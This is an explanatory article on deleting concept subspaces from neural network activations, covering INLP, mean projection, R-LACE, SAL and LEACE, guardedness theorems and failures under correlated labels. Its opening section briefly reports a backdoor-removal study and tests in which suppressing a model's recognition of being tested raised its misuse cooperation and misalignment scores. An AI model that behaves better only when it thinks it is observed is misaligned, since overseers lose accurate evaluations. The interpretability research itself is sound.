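# When does deleting a subspace remove only the intended concept?

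## What does it mean to delete a concept from a neural network?

A neural network turns its input, like a sentence or an image, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Deleting a concept means editing those lists so that they no longer carry some labelled property of the input, such as the gender of a job applicant or the grammatical number of a noun. Researchers usually look for a few directions in the space of all possible lists that seem to carry the property, then set each list's component along those directions to zero. This is called subspace deletion, or subspace ablation.

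Fairness researchers use concept deletion to remove protected attributes such as gender. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) removes a gender subspace from the internal vectors of the language model BERT, and *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) makes a comparable edit to the weights of selected layers. Deletion can also improve document search. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) deletes information about language from vectors that represent summaries of Swiss court cases, after which a search more often finds the matching summary in another language. Other researchers delete a concept to test whether it affects a model's behaviour. If a model starts to choose the wrong verb forms after grammatical number is deleted, that is evidence that it was using grammatical number.

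Safety work has both motives. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, delete the direction of a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a secret trigger sets off. Safety assessments use a related method called steering, which subtracts the same vector from every activation, regardless of how much of that vector the activation contained. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of material in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes testers who suppressed vectors for the model's recognition that it was being tested; the model then cooperated more with misuse. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a similar subtraction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%. Whether 8% is the more accurate score depends on whether the subtraction removed only test recognition.

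### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at a given layer for an input, or for one word-piece (a token) of it. Layers are the successive steps of the computation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from through a linear map and then adds its result to. At any point, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there until another cancels it, and if someone deletes a direction from the stream, a later layer can add to that direction again.

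The case for deleting directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features, the properties it works with, as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point that lies more or less far along thousands of directions, with pictures of cats landing near one another because they all lie far along "furriness" and "pointy-earedness". If the hypothesis is right, deleting a feature means setting the activation's distance along that feature's direction to zero and leaving its other distances unchanged.

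### The arithmetic

Write x for the activation and v for a direction of length one. The dot product v·x is the amount of x that lies along v, and the deletion subtracts exactly that amount:

x′ = x − v(v·x)

If x = (5, 0, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the amount of x along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3. Subtracting 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0) from x leaves x′ = (3.2, −2.4, 2), which has nothing left along v because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The deletion changed the second number from 0 to −2.4. Removing a direction differs from switching off a neuron because a direction usually involves many neurons.

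For a subspace of k dimensions, put k unit vectors at right angles to one another into the columns of a matrix V. With I for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the deletion is

x′ = (I − VVᵀ)x

Here Vᵀx lists the k amounts, and multiplying by V rebuilds the part of x that they describe. Adding (0, 0, 1) as a second column in the example gives x′ = (3.2, −2.4, 0). The columns must be at right angles to each other, because otherwise the formula would subtract their shared part twice.

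Zeroing is also different from shrinking, which can be undone. Some debiasing methods apply a "soft" projection that removes only a fraction of each component, and a classifier or later layer can compensate with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests a filter that shrinks components in this way. Newly fitted linear classifiers scored a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the filter, averaged over three models and seven target properties. A true projection has no inverse, because it maps different vectors to the same one. For example, (5, 0, 2) and (3.2, −2.4, 2) both become (3.2, −2.4, 2), so the original can't be recovered from the result.

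The null space of a matrix W is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. If the rows of W are the weights of a linear classifier, the classifier gives the same output for every activation in the null space. A widely used deletion method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) relies on this. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, then projects every activation onto the classifier's null space.

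All the projections so far are orthogonal, meaning that they leave whatever is perpendicular to the deleted directions untouched. An oblique projection measures the amount along v but subtracts it along some other direction u:

x′ = x − u(v·x)/(v·u)

With u = (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), the same activation becomes (3.2, −2.4, 0.5). Nothing remains along v, as before, but the third number has changed from 2 to 0.5. There are good reasons to accept this apparent defect. Kim and colleagues choose u perpendicular to the directions they want to protect, so the subtraction cannot affect them. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the smallest average edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier is in general oblique.

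### Which direction, and where

Researchers commonly find the direction v in two ways. One is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from activations, and use its weight vector as v. The other, simpler way is to use the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it.

A probe's weights and the difference in means can point in different directions. Suppose a concept raises the first number of an activation by one, while the second number is unrelated to the concept but shares the first one's random noise. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point partly along the second number. The difference in means points only along the first. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting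 a concept from finding the direction along which activations change with it. The difference in means estimates that direction only when other factors are controlled. If the examples with the concept are also longer or ruder than the others, the difference in means will also reflect length and rudeness.

Once we have a direction, we must still decide where to delete it. Deleting it at one layer changes the activation there but does not constrain later layers. Fel and colleagues deleted the background of bird photographs (land or water) at layer nine of DINOv2, an image model, while continuing to train the whole model. The score of a newly trained linear probe at that layer fell to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

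The alternative is to delete at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) did this in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, which often responded to mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question. The paper took the direction from layer 40 and deleted it at all 80 layers, because later layers might otherwise add it back. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 test prompts to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the halves used for fitting and testing were swapped. Deleting a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23.

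A permanent edit of the weights achieves the same thing as a deletion at every layer. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, replace it with

W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

The stream is a sum, so if no term has a component along v, the sum has none either. For this reason, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats deleting v at run time and editing it out of the weights as interchangeable. This holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including the tokens' starting vectors and any constant terms. Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34, with a separately estimated direction for each, so their change is permanent but is not a deletion everywhere in the model. In practice, the main difference is that deletion at run time requires control over the running model, whereas anyone can pass on a file of edited weights.

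### Three readings of "only the intended concept"

The claim that a deletion removed only gender, or only refusal, can mean at least three things: that a classifier can no longer detect the concept from the activations, that the model no longer uses the concept to produce its output, or that no other behaviour has changed.

A concept can be readable from a network without being used, because a network may hold information that plays no part in a given decision. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the literature often conflates readability with use. They argue that a successful probe shows that a representation has formed, but only an intervention can show that later computation depends on it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé screener that is allowed to represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does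 not depend on it. A screener that did so would meet the requirement that the concept not be used, but fail the requirement that it not be readable. Belrose and colleagues concede that "use" is often vague, and work instead with a necessary condition, that a model cannot use what its activations do not contain. This approach is sound, provided that the test of what the activations contain is as powerful as the model and covers every place from which the model could retrieve the concept.

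A made-up hiring screener shows how much can go wrong when we test only whether a concept can be read from a network. The screener represents each application as three numbers. To encode gender, it adds v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for men and subtracts v for women. Management experience adds 1 to the second number, and the third number records test results. Neither differs between men and women in this pool. The final score is five times the second number plus the third, so a man scores eight points higher than an otherwise identical woman.

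An engineer now deletes v. No classifier can then predict gender from the three numbers better than chance. But the screener also has an unedited activation for the applicant's first name, and a later layer copies half a step of gender from there back along v, so the man still outscores the otherwise identical woman by four points. The deletion also affects management experience, which used to add five points. Its direction overlaps with v, so its effect on the second number falls from 1 to 0.36, and it now adds only 1.8 points. Someone who checked only with a probe for gender at the edited layer would miss both the remaining discrimination and the undervaluing of managers.

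The requirement that no other behaviour change is the hardest to make precise. Hardly any deletion could meet it literally. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, deleting even the random direction, which barely changed the rate of clarifying questions, altered the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one split and 44 in the other. People can instead check a list of behaviours, allowing some change in each, so the strength of the claim depends on the list. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a fairly full list to test whether knowledge has been erased: questions about the concept itself, questions about neighbouring topics, a general knowledge test, the fluency of answers, and how easily a little further training brings the knowledge back.

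### Two ways to fail, four assumptions

Deleting a concept can cause collateral damage, which is the loss or change of information other than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues removed a backdoor direction without protecting neighbouring directions, the model gave more harmful answers because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions involved in its refusals.

Deletion can also remove too little. Residual information is whatever someone can still learn about the concept from the edited activations. Recovery is the return of the concept's use or effect through later layers, a changed readout or further training. Ravfogel and colleagues deleted gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting it fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

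In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both failures with scores from 0 to 1, called completeness (how thoroughly the target is removed) and selectivity (how little a second property changes). They used the null-space method to delete the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from BERT's final layer. At its best setting, the method scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Every English noun has a number, so the scoring probes had not been trained on activations like those a deletion produces, and Canby and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the low completeness score.

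For a deletion to remove the intended concept and nothing else, four things have to hold.

1. The concept is linear, in the sense that it occupies a few directions at the layer in question. Lee and colleagues collect cases where a single direction will not do: some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and deleting one axis of a circle flattens it into a line on which many of the days remain apart. The way researchers label the concept matters as well. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white piece" reached 62–75% accuracy, and probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.
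2. The chosen subspace is the right one. A direction that predicts the concept in one set of examples may be a correlate of it, or one of many that carry it. Ravfogel and colleagues found gender in word vectors spread over dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.
3. Other features lie outside that subspace. This would follow if all feature directions stood at right angles, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that they rarely do so perfectly, and a network that stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition) cannot keep them all perpendicular.
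4. Nothing later rebuilds the concept. Deleting v at every layer stops later layers from writing along v. It does not stop them from working the concept out again, from other tokens or from a nonlinear trace, and writing the answer along some different direction.

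## How do the main methods choose which subspace to delete, and what do they guarantee?

Early debiasing work deleted directions that people had picked by hand, such as the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". The main methods today learn the directions from activations labelled for the concept. Each produces one fixed map that can be applied to new activations without their labels. The methods optimise different objectives, and for the same binary concept one may delete a single dimension and another several hundred.

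### Deleting what a probe uses

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe to predict the concept and projects the activations onto the probe's null space. A new probe trained on the projected activations can often still predict the concept, since several directions may each carry some information about it. INLP therefore repeats both steps until no new probe beats guessing the most common label.

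Each probe is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the rounds together are equivalent to a single orthogonal projection onto the intersection of the probes' null spaces. The code rebuilds this projection from the collected probe directions at every round, because multiplying dozens of projection matrices accumulates rounding errors. When the concept has two values, each probe is a single vector and each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, and used 300 probes on BERT's vectors for short biographies.

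Each round minimises the prediction error of one probe, given the rounds before it, but the procedure doesn't minimise the number of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues nevertheless took the large number of rounds as evidence that the word vectors contain dozens to hundreds of gender directions, an estimate that later methods showed was wrong.

### Deleting the difference in means

INLP often uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. Only the points nearest the gap determine the boundary, so its direction may not reflect how the other points are distributed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead uses every point. Its method, mean projection, deletes the direction between the two class means, so both classes have the same average activation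 afterward. A concept with n values takes n − 1 projections. On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced a two-class gender classifier to chance accuracy, while INLP needed 14 rounds.

INLP raised the agreement between the vectors' similarities and human similarity judgements from 0.373 to 0.489 on SimLex-999, a standard test, but the improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the probes could barely predict gender any more. As a control, they applied one mean projection and then deleted 34 random directions. Over 500 runs the agreement averaged 0.478, about as high as with INLP. The extra rounds also disturbed the rest of the space. INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of forty random words, compared with 8 for mean projection.

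### Deleting what hurts the best predictor most

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, also arrived at a single direction, by way of an optimisation problem with two opposing sides. One side chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor to make its loss small. The other chooses an orthogonal projection P, which deletes k dimensions, to make the same loss large:

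min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(y, θ·Px) over all examples

INLP deletes the direction given by the best current predictor's weights, whereas the goal in this formulation is to find the deletion after which even the best predictor does badly. If the predictor is a linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the direction Xᵀy, where X is the matrix of activations, one per row, and y is the vector of concept labels. For centred data, Xᵀy is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP would instead delete the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is generally different. Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP doesn't always find the smallest subspace.

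For classification they have no formula, so their algorithm, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), searches numerically. The search is harder because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging the map that deletes the first coordinate with the one that deletes the second gives a map that halves both. R-LACE permits such averages during the search. It alternates gradient steps on θ and P, and after each step on P it moves P back to the nearest permitted matrix. The user sets k, ideally to the smallest value that brings the predictor's accuracy down to chance.

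In all the R-LACE classification experiments, k = 1 was enough. For gender in BERT's biography vectors, INLP needed about 100 rounds to do the same. The length of an INLP run is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies, because a probe can use many directions that are merely correlated with the one that matters, and INLP deletes them one after another. There is no proof that R-LACE's numerical search finds the best deletion, but a user can check the result by training new probes.

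### Deleting the directions that covary with the label

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, use covariances to choose the subspace instead of training a predictor. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), builds a matrix of the covariances between each activation coordinate and each label value, with one row per coordinate and one column per label value. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then gives perpendicular directions in activation space, ranked by how strongly they covary with the labels. SAL deletes the top k. To choose k, the user sets a threshold and takes the smallest k for which the ratio of the first singular value to the (k+1)th exceeds it. SAL has no training loop, so it took 0.03 seconds on the word vectors, compared with 50 seconds for INLP.

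One of their results looks odd beside the others because deleting the top direction from the GloVe vectors left a linear classifier's gender accuracy at 100%, and only deleting the second brought it down to 50.2%. This is probably because the published algorithm assumes centred data but doesn't subtract the mean. Without that step, the two columns of the matrix are proportional to the two class means, whose largest shared component is the average of all the word vectors. The first deletion would remove that average, leaving the difference between the classes to be removed by the second.

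### Why one direction is enough

Mean projection, R-LACE and SAL start from different ideas and arrive at nearly the same direction. A theorem in *LEACE* explains why. Let X be the activation and Z the label, and suppose that every label value occurs. Then three conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z: no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss we use.
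2. Every class has the same mean activation.
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label value.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, are convex, but the number of misclassified examples is not.

The step from equal means to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor b + AX, with A for its weights, and look at its loss L within one class z:

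E[L(b + AX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + A·E[X | Z = z], z)

If all the classes have the same mean μ, the right-hand side is L(b + Aμ, z), where b + Aμ is the same guess for every input. Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor's loss is at least the loss of this constant guess, so the predictor can't do better than the best constant guess.

The converse is easiest to see with two classes and cross-entropy. Let p be the share of examples that have the concept. The best constant guess is p. If no linear predictor improves on it, the loss must be flat where all the weights are zero. Its slope there is p(E[X] − E[X | Z = 1]), which is zero only if the examples with the concept have the same mean as the whole data set, and therefore the same mean as the examples without it.

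The equivalence of equal means and zero covariance follows from an identity. Write Zⱼ for the indicator that equals 1 when the label is j and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(X, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j)(E[X | Z = j] − E[X])

The left side is zero exactly when class j has the overall mean. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where LEACE's lead author works, rewrites the right side as pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)δⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of class j and δⱼ is the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all the other classes combined. The covariance vector and the difference in means therefore have the same direction but different lengths. For a two-valued concept, mean projection, SAL on centred data and the exact regression solution of the adversarial problem all delete the same line.

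The theorem also implies that for a concept with k values, deleting at most k − 1 dimensions is enough. The concept has k covariance vectors, but they sum to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. Once those are deleted, no linear predictor can do better than a constant in the sense of condition 1. *LEACE* points out that mean projection already had this guarantee, though without a proof, and so did SAL if the directions it deletes span all the covariance vectors. If the threshold stops SAL earlier, some covariance remains and the guarantee fails.

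### Choosing the smallest change

Suppose we edit activations with a map r(x) = Px + b, where P is any matrix. The covariance between the edited activation and the label is P times the original covariance, so by the theorem, the map guards the concept if and only if P sends every covariance vector to zero. New editing methods, such as *MidSteer* (2026), still build on this condition.

This condition fixes what P must delete, but not what P should do with everything else. One option is orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point in the remaining subspace. The INLP and R-LACE papers both give this as a reason for using it. But the condition doesn't require projecting onto that particular subspace. Of all the maps that satisfy the condition, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the one with the smallest mean squared distance between x and r(x).

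The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the mean activation μ and then applies W, the whitening transformation. Whitening rescales and mixes the coordinates so that each has variance one and no two are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance vectors, so it keeps only the part of the activation responsible for the correlation with the concept. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. (If the activations don't vary in some direction, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

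For a two-valued concept this becomes an oblique projection. Write c for the covariance vector and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations:

r(x) = x − c(v·(x − μ))/(v·c), with v = Σ⁻¹c

The vector v is proportional to the weights of the regression that INLP would fit in its first round. LEACE uses these weights to calculate how much to subtract, then subtracts that amount along the difference in means.

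A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the activation be (x₁, x₂) with mean zero. Both coordinates have variance 1, their covariance is 0.6, and only x₁ covaries with the concept, so c points along (1, 0). Every map that guards the concept must send (1, 0) to zero, which means that its output can depend on x₂ alone and has the form (a·x₂, b·x₂). The mean squared change is

E[(x₁ − a·x₂)²] + E[(x₂ − b·x₂)²] = (1 − 1.2a + a²) + (1 − b)²

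This is smallest at a = 0.6 and b = 1. The general formula gives the same result. In it, Σ⁻¹c points along (1, −0.6), so LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.6·x₂ from the first coordinate and leaves 0.6·x₂. The table compares this result with those of orthogonal deletion and INLP, which here uses a least-squares probe.

| Deletion | Result | Mean squared change | Linearly guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal deletion of (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 1.00 | yes |
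| LEACE | (0.6·x₂, x₂) | 0.64 | yes |
| INLP, one round | (0.6·s, s), where s = (0.6·x₁ + x₂)/1.36 | 0.47 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.00 | yes |

Orthogonal deletion discards x₁ entirely. LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂. This estimate can't reintroduce the concept linearly, because x₂ has no covariance with the concept. If x₁ and x₂ had been uncorrelated, the estimate would have been zero and the two maps would have been identical. LEACE's result still has a component along (1, 0), so we can't test whether the deletion worked by checking that this component is gone.

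The first round of INLP puts every activation on the line through (0.6, 1), the same line LEACE uses. But with INLP, an activation's position on that line still depends on x₁, which covaries with the concept, so a second round is necessary. In two dimensions, that round removes the only dimension left.

Filling in can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. For example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (0.6, 1). When LEACE was applied at every layer of language models, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the calculation broke down. The procedure now includes a check for whether the edit would raise the total variance. If it would, LEACE is blended with the orthogonal projection just enough to prevent the increase. The blend still guards the concept because both maps send the covariance vectors to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

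If the label of every activation is known, an even smaller edit is possible. For two equally common classes, it shifts each class toward the other by half the difference in means, so that their means become equal. EleutherAI warns against training a new network on the result. Because the shift depends on the label, it can leave nonlinear traces of the label in the data, and in preliminary experiments new networks often extracted the concept better from the edited data than from the original. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept, since it applies one fixed map to every activation.

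### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem holds exactly for the distribution used to compute the means and covariances, which in practice is a finite sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a difference between the class means remains on new data. If the concept's original signal was strong relative to the estimation error, the squared size of that difference in whitened coordinates is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. A layer twice as wide therefore needs about twice as many examples to keep the difference the same size.

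People often train a new linear probe on the edited activations and take a chance-level score as evidence that the deletion worked. But if they fit and score the probe on the same data used to fit LEACE, the score is at chance by construction, as He and colleagues point out. This would be true however badly the deletion worked on other data. A meaningful check requires new examples, preferably from the population where the model will be used.

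Small samples cause a different problem for INLP. Shao and colleagues removed information about the writers' ethnicity from vectors for social media posts. They had ethnicity labels for only 5,000 of the 100,000 posts used to train a sentiment classifier. Before the deletion, sentiment accuracy was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on how strongly ethnicity and sentiment were correlated in the data. It stayed at 0.71 to 0.76 with SAL but fell to 0.57 to 0.59 with INLP. With few examples in many dimensions, a new probe can probably find an accidental pattern in every round, which INLP then deletes too.

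The restriction to convex losses matters because a linear rule can still predict a linearly guarded concept with high accuracy. Suppose an edited activation is a single number. In the class with the concept, nine examples have the value 1 and one has −9. In the other class, nine have −1 and one has 9. Both means are zero, so the activations linearly guard the concept. Yet the rule "positive means the concept is present" is right for 18 of the 20 examples. A logistic regression fitted to these points wouldn't produce this rule, because its loss penalizes the two outliers so heavily that the best fit is a constant. *Null It Out* defined guardedness by accuracy, and by that definition this concept isn't guarded.

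Haghighatkhah and colleagues identified outliers as the weakness of mean projection. Their alternative deletes the line between two Tukey medians, which are points with as many examples as possible on every side. This does guarantee a minimum number of classification errors, but the minimum is tiny in high dimensions, about one example in 301 for 300-dimensional word vectors. They also prove that no single projection can guarantee much more than that for every data set. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend mean projection for practical use.

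The guarantee can fail even for a chain of linear classifiers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) examines whether a classifier trained for another task on the edited activations makes predictions that reveal the deleted concept. With two output classes, they don't, under certain assumptions. With more than two, they can reveal it completely, even though the classifier is only a linear map followed by a step that turns scores into probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover predictors that are nonlinear from the start. For example, if one class sits at −2 and 2 and the other at −1 and 1, their means are equal, but a predictor can still tell them apart by their distance from zero. Some methods aim to stop nonlinear predictors, but according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), the earlier ones offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

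The theorem also covers only the edited activations. Fitting a separate map for each layer of the unedited model doesn't extend the guarantee to the other layers, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. LEACE therefore fits the maps in order, passing the edited activations forward before fitting the next map. Each layer's input then meets the condition on the fitting data, though the layer can still compute nonlinear functions of that input.

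"Smallest change" refers to squared distance. LEACE's guarantee is unusually strong because the same map is optimal however we weight the coordinates. So for any fixed linear readout of the activation, no other map of the form Px + b that guards the concept changes the readout less in mean square. But even the smallest possible change can erase a readout completely. In the two-dimensional example, a later layer that reads x₁ − 0.6·x₂ gets zero for every input after LEACE. *The Medium Is Not the Message* notes that projections like this also change the relations among the surviving coordinates. In the example, x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.6, and after LEACE one is an exact multiple of the other.

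A different map may be more useful even though it moves the activations further. Suppose we also want to predict another label, whose covariance with the activation is (1, 0.5). LEACE reduces this covariance to (0.3, 0.5). The map that returns (2·x₂, x₂) guards the concept equally well and keeps the covariance at (1, 0.5), but its mean squared change is 2.6 instead of 0.64. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) develops a method that chooses the covariance-preserving map.

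## What happens when the concept is correlated with something worth keeping?

The concept someone wants to delete is often correlated with what the network is supposed to predict. For example, sentences that contradict each other contain words such as "never" more often than other sentences, and patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. Most deletion methods use only activations and concept labels, which don't show how much of the difference between examples with and without the concept comes from the concept and how much from the network's task.

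### A probe that leans on the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for the concept can put weight on task information even when it doesn't need that information to predict the concept. They assume conditions that look ideal for INLP. The activation divides cleanly into task coordinates and concept coordinates, the latter being those that would change if the concept in the input changed. A linear probe can predict the concept perfectly from the concept coordinates alone.

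The remaining assumption, about the correlation, concerns the examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept coordinates. Kumar and colleagues assume that the task coordinates of these few examples would also separate them by concept.

Their lemma is that a support vector machine trained on the whole activation will then give the task coordinates some weight. A support vector machine maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Tilting the concept-only probe slightly, so that it also uses the task coordinates, moves the nearest examples away from the boundary, because their task coordinates agree with their concept labels. Other examples may move closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough tilt still widens the margin. The support vector machine therefore won't choose the concept-only probe. Logistic regression has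 the same problem if it trains for long enough on separable data, because under mild conditions it converges to the same boundary.

In a made-up example, each of four activations has a task value followed by a concept value. Two examples have the concept, (0.75, 1) and (0.5, 2), and two don't, (−0.75, −1) and (0.5, −2). A probe that used only the concept value would classify all four correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (0.6, 0.8) also classifies them correctly, and a support vector machine would choose it because its margin of 1.25 is the widest possible.

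INLP now deletes that direction. The point (0.5, 2) has a component of 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9 along it and becomes (−0.64, 0.48). The point (0.5, −2) has a component of 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3 along it and becomes (1.28, −0.96). Both points had a task value of 0.5, so a task classifier that used only the sign of the first number gave them the same answer before the deletion. The edited first number is 0.64 times the task value minus 0.48 times the concept value, so the classifier now depends on the concept and gives the two points opposite answers.

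The theorem extends this to the whole procedure. If the first probe uses both concept and task coordinates, its projection mixes them, and later projections can't separate them. If the probe uses only task coordinates, the projection damages the task and leaves the concept intact. Each further round along a new direction shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero, as two rounds do in the example.

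### Deleting a concept that the classifier never used

To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained each task classifier only on examples with the same concept value, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. A good deletion should therefore leave its accuracy unchanged. They ran INLP on data with different levels of correlation between the binary concept and task labels, measured by κ, the share of examples where the two labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the labels always agree.

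One task was to detect contradictions between two sentences, and the concept to delete was the presence of negation words. At every κ above 0.5, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. In the other two real tasks, which used tweets, one classifier detected whether a tweet mentioned another user while INLP deleted the author's gender, and the other predicted sentiment while INLP deleted the author's race. Accuracy on both fell below 60% whenever there was any correlation. The task classifiers stayed frozen throughout, so INLP could have removed the information they needed or just moved it to where they couldn't use it. Either way, the effect on behaviour is much the same for a deployed network with fixed later layers.

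Stopping deletion as soon as task accuracy begins to fall can leave a classifier that depends more on the concept than the original did. Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. They measured dependence on length by lengthening or shortening sentences and recording how the classifier's output changed. With κ at 0.8, accuracy dropped at the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any deletion.

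Adversarial training, which trains the network and a concept probe against each other, also did not reliably stop classifiers from relying on the concept. Kumar and colleagues measured this reliance by testing a classifier on examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words, and comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier that ignored the concept. On the contradiction task, adversarial training reduced the reliance but left much of it in place, and it made no significant difference on the other data sets. In another run, it caused a classifier that had not relied on the concept to start relying on it.

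On the contradiction task, the adversarial probe's accuracy levelled off near κ instead of falling to 50%. A probe can predict the concept from the task with accuracy κ, so this would happen even if the concept's own coordinates were gone. But a probe could also score κ while those coordinates remained, so the score doesn't show whether the removal worked. INLP's usual stopping rule, that no new probe should beat chance, is too demanding here because removing the concept's own coordinates wouldn't satisfy it while the task information remained intact.

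### Two kinds of guardedness that exclude each other

Correlation also tilts the difference in means, even though that difference doesn't depend on a margin. In the four-point example, the mean is (0.625, 1.5) with the concept and (−0.125, −1.5) without it. The difference, (0.75, 3), has a task component because the groups differ in their average task value. Deleting this direction makes the two means equal, as linear guardedness requires. However, the two points that shared a task value of 0.5 end up with task values of 0 and about 0.94.

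He and colleagues proved that no choice of direction would avoid this kind of distortion. They distinguish two targets: global guardedness, where no linear predictor can detect the concept in the population as a whole, and task-conditional guardedness, where none can detect it among examples with the same task label. In the hospital case, a linear predictor could not detect the chest tube across all patients under global guardedness, or among patients with the same diagnosis under task-conditional guardedness.

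Suppose the activations are conditionally guarded. Within each task group, examples with and without the concept then have the same mean. Call it m₀ when the task label is 0 and m₁ when it is 1. Let π₁ be the share of examples with the concept whose task label is 1, and π₀ the same share among examples without the concept. The overall means are

with the concept: (1 − π₁)m₀ + π₁m₁ = m₀ + π₁(m₁ − m₀)

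without the concept: (1 − π₀)m₀ + π₀m₁ = m₀ + π₀(m₁ − m₀)

Subtracting one from the other gives

β(m₁ − m₀), with β = π₁ − π₀

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. So either β is zero, meaning the task and concept are unassociated, or m₁ equals m₀, and then no linear predictor can do better at the task than a constant guess.

When task and concept are associated, activations that are globally guarded but still useful to a linear task classifier must reveal the concept within at least one task group. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning information about the concept beyond what the task label reveals. They contrast it with imputation, which is guessing the concept from the task label alone, as someone could do from a patient's diagnosis without any activations.

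In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues studied, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), compared with 11% of images without a tube, so β is 0.77. Suppose a diagnostic score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for patients without one, whether or not they have a tube. Then the score averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for patients without one. A deletion that guards the tube globally has to cancel this 0.77 difference.

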